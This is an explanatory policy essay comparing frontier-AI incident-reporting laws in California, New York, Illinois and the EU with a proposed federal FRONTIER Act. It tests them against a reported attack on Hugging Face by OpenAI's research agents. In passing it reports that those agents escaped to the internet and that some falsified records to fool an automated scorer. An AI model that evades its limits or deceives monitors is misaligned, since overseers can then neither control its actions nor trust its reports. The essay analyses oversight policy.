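Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump's response unserious. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, he complained that the companies had warned that AI was developing faster than its safeguards, and that Trump had responded by renaming it and asking the companies to regulate themselves. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the new force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

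The charge of self-policing is fair, since the companies choose their auditors and decide what to publish. But the accord could still be useful. An outside auditor may find a problem that an internal team missed, and a director who has received a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance. These benefits depend on what the auditors can see and whether a company can dismiss one who criticizes it, and the published commitments don't specify either.

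Most AI customers are civilians, and Clayton, as an intelligence chief, may be inclined to keep secret the information that hospitals, schools or other developers need. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* observes that his appointment gives AI policy a strong national-security focus. But his career was mostly in corporate law and financial regulation, and he had led the intelligence agencies only since August, so he is less likely to treat every AI problem as an intelligence matter. The concern about secrecy does not depend on his personality, however, because the White House had already kept its unclassified testing framework private.

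Michael's role is harder to defend. He was the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum behind the supply-chain label. He now leads the committee that will decide how developers should warn the government about jailbreaks and breaches. Anthropic would send that committee sensitive information about its weaknesses while still fighting the Pentagon in court. Anthropic also knows how quickly a reported jailbreak led to the June shutdown.

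A company in that position might report as little as it safely could. The administration could reduce the problem by routing notices to a technical office such as CAISI, with written limits on how other agencies may use them. Michael's committee could still receive warnings of serious threats, but developers would not have to call it first.

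## Reporting duties set by ordinary legislation

Three states had already made some of the White House accord's promises compulsory by the time six technology executives signed it. California was first, when its governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly a year before the accord. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with nearly the same definitions. None of these laws depends on an emergency, a foreign threat or an argument about what "national defense" means. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass anything similar, Capitol News Illinois reported.

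### The three state laws

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; the revoked federal reporting rule had left it somewhat unclear whether these counted. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

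The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or from a model that evades control. The law excludes lawful federal government activity, so it doesn't cover the military uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over.

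A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The developer writes the framework itself, but the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

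California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

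Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and sends them to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can also write its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, and the Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

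New York also forbids large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state without first filing a statement of their owners and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The Act gives no grounds for refusing a complete statement, so the requirement is only a little like a license.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts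 AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial run before the first compulsory audit.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Fullest duties apply to | Developers over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations |
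| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Protection of secrets | Redactions; incident reports exempt from public-records law | The same | The same, plus limits on auditors | Confidentiality duty on officials |
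| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. The state fines also apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty sections set no fine for failing to do so.

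### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further because it lets officials ask their own questions. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

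Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents the Act requires a company to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. These powers go further than the American state laws, which mostly require only reports.

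The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply to new models. It can make binding requests and fine companies that ignore them or give misleading answers. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which none of the three state laws allows. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

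However, the Act has a large gap. It generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, which is when the agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a national system that requires large developers to publish frameworks and hire independent auditors every year. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive some of the reports.

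The bill has two tiers, based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer would be one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer would be one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

Very large developers would also face an assessment by an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework required, whereas a federal verifier would judge whether that was enough, by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the verifier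 a reason to be strict, but there is no agreed method for weighing better medicine against a small chance of a pandemic.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no progress since the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, new wording on containment.

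The bill grew out of a broader proposal, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the earlier draft, from June, would have restricted state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this restriction could override all three state frontier laws. Overriding them would be a poor exchange if federal agencies took a year or more to write their own rules, because the state duties could lapse before anything replaced them.

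### Two federal investigations and a new Congress

Federal investigators can demand records without this bill. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. The FTC can compel answers under oath, including on subjects a company would leave out of a voluntary report. But an inquiry that ends with a settlement or a study doesn't give officials regular warnings.

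Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the same attack in September. Senators can ask who ignored which warning, a question the outside review of the attack was not allowed to cover. They can also publish their findings, though a company preparing for a public hearing will be careful about what it writes down.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. The Democratic majorities elected in November will control the committees' agendas and subpoenas, so Hawley's investigation will depend on whether the new chairs want to continue it. The new majorities may also be less willing to override the three state laws, all of which Democratic governors signed. President Trump could veto any bill, however, and overturning a veto takes two thirds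 of each chamber, so a reporting statute would still need his consent or Republican votes. The most likely early change is therefore more hearings and document demands.

### The Hugging Face attack under each set of rules

If all the state and European rules had been in force on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, the definition of an incident would have mattered more than the deadlines.

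The three states recognize the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

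Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion, which leaves only the fourth kind. Some agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, but OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a control, or that the agents' conduct did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cautious company might report anyway, but one that wanted to stay silent would have a respectable legal argument.

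The table gives the last day for a notice if the reporting period started on 20 July. In the second case, which is invented, the attack also disabled hospital equipment and injured a patient.

| | The attack as it happened | With an injured patient |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no duty to report | 4 August |
| New York | Probably no duty to report | 23 July |
| Illinois | Probably no duty to report | 23 July |
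| EU, under its voluntary code of practice | 25 July, if the rules covered the model | 25 July at the latest, on the same condition |

If other patients were still in danger, the three states' 24-hour rule would have required a notice by 21 July. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period could also have started before 20 July, because it begins when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The European date comes from the EU's 2025 code of practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the company could have argued that the Act didn't apply to them.

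OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, so none of these deadlines would have informed the victim sooner. The Medicare breach is a better test of speed, because OpenAI emailed the Australian agency at least 29 days after recording the breach. Even California's 15-day deadline would have roughly halved that delay, but the states' definitions would probably have excluded this case too. If they had covered it, OpenAI would have had to report to an American state, but none of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim.

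The FRONTIER Act would fix part of this, because its definition of an incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. That definition would probably have covered both attacks, and it might also have covered what an OpenAI team saw in May, when agents reached the internet weeks before Hugging Face became a target. But the bill's definitions don't explain what counts as "loss of control", and companies would need to know whether an agent that opens a forbidden web page for two seconds qualifies.

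Other parts of the state laws might have led to an earlier warning. A quarterly summary of internal risks could have mentioned the agents' behavior in May if OpenAI had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on such risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, so a worried engineer could have gone to the state attorney general. Both routes depend on someone at the company recognizing the danger, which OpenAI's incident leaders failed to do in July.

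It is hard to know how California's system performed because incident reports are confidential, and the first annual summary, due by 1 January 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated.

### Regulating developers instead of models

All of these laws use training compute to decide which models matter. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should instead identify large developers, for example by their annual spending on AI research or computing. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

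Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in an earlier California bill. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI introduced the two models. Part of the models' new ability came from computing power used after training, which such a threshold doesn't count.

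Training compute is also hard to count. Developers use models to generate training data, and some training runs fail and have to be restarted. It isn't obvious whether the total should include that computation. A future model might also continue learning after release, so its total would keep growing. Two states with the same threshold could count differently and so cover different models, and a company could adjust its methods to stay just below the threshold.

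The state laws partly follow this advice by adding a revenue test, and the FRONTIER Act goes further with its spending test. But their frameworks still apply only to models over the compute threshold. A large developer could therefore have to explain its biggest model to the state but not a smaller one that was better at hacking. An entity-based law would let officials ask about everything the company does, including how it protects research secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. This makes it particularly well suited to gathering information. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now.

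A laboratory that spends $5 billion on research but has no revenue would not be a large developer under any of the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because all of them require revenue. A threshold based on spending alone would include that laboratory but would still miss a company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. A law could cover such a company with a separate trigger based on the model's test results.

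### Cost, overlap and secrecy

Industry groups objected to these laws from the beginning. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called California's bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and "untethered to measurable standards", according to the Kiowa County Press. The second criticism is fairer than the first, because the law lets each company set its own risk thresholds. The law also accepts the model documentation that leading developers already publish, which limits the added burden.

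Audits will cost more, and their quality is uncertain. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes a critic who said nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor. Legislators then required auditors to be competent and independent, after recommendations from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. The trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That objection supports the FRONTIER Act's approach as much as it counts against Illinois's, because federal licensing of auditors would address much of it.

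So far there is little sign that the state laws form an unmanageable patchwork. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A developer could write one incident report, meet the strictest deadline, and send the report to all three states. Each law also provides a way for developers to meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, although Illinois requires that rule to include independent audits. The differences could grow if New York's office uses its power to add requirements or if more states pass laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards to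 prevent that.

**Reports could also help an attacker.** Critics raised this danger about the revoked federal rule, and under the state laws a thief could target any of three agencies. The states have limited the danger by requiring little information. An incident report needs only a date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The quarterly summaries are more sensitive, and the laws require officials to restrict access to them. Unlike the federal rule, the state laws don't require disclosure of where the large computing clusters are.

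Limited reports give officials less information, and state officials also lack access to the classified tests and intelligence that the NSA uses. An emergency-management office doesn't need a security clearance to call a hospital, but it may not be able to tell whether a new model is exceptionally good at hacking. New York and Illinois can charge developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should help them hire technical staff, but they would still depend on the federal government for secret intelligence. All three states are allowed to share incident reports with federal agencies but are not required to.

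### Free-speech challenges

A company might argue that the First Amendment protects it from having to describe the dangers of its own products. Courts usually give governments some freedom to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, but are more skeptical when a company must give an opinion.

Two rulings against California in 2024 show the risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court held that the social-media company X was likely to win its challenge to a law requiring platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court kept in place an order blocking a requirement that companies assess in writing how their online services might harm children. Companies would have given those assessments to the state on request rather than to the public, so confidentiality alone may not protect a reporting law.

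Incident notices should be the easiest part to defend because they report facts, such as the date of a break-in. Frameworks and risk assessments are easier to challenge because they involve judgments about uncertain dangers. The states can reply that the 2024 cases concerned companies' views on other people's speech, whereas a developer's framework describes how it runs its own dangerous operations, and that the duty to send quarterly summaries applies to assessments the company has already made. These are good distinctions, but a judge might not accept them all. California and New York both included clauses that preserve the rest of their laws if a court strikes down one part, so incident reporting could remain in force even if the framework requirements are struck down.

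### Whether these laws make emergency powers unnecessary

Ordinary legislation can largely give governments the information they need about frontier models, without stretching the Defense Production Act. Three states created reporting duties through normal votes, with public deadlines and penalties, and major developers supported much of the result. The EU added document demands and testing. A company that objects can cite the statute and take its case to court.

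The best objection to relying on ordinary legislation is delay. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but the first audits are not due to begin until 2028, nearly 18 months later. If the trend Britain's AI Security Institute measured in February continued, the cyber tasks leading models can handle would become about 14 times as long in that time. Still, an emergency order would not produce trained auditors any faster. Legislators could shorten the wait by making incident reporting take effect first, as Illinois did, and by extending it to break-ins and escapes that injure nobody.

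The state laws don't address how to stop a dangerous model. Ordinary legislation can do so, as the EU's power to restrict or withdraw models shows, but the EU has yet to show that it could act within hours. In the United States, a state official who received a 24-hour warning about a model could pass it to the federal government, whose fastest tool would still be a letter like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June.
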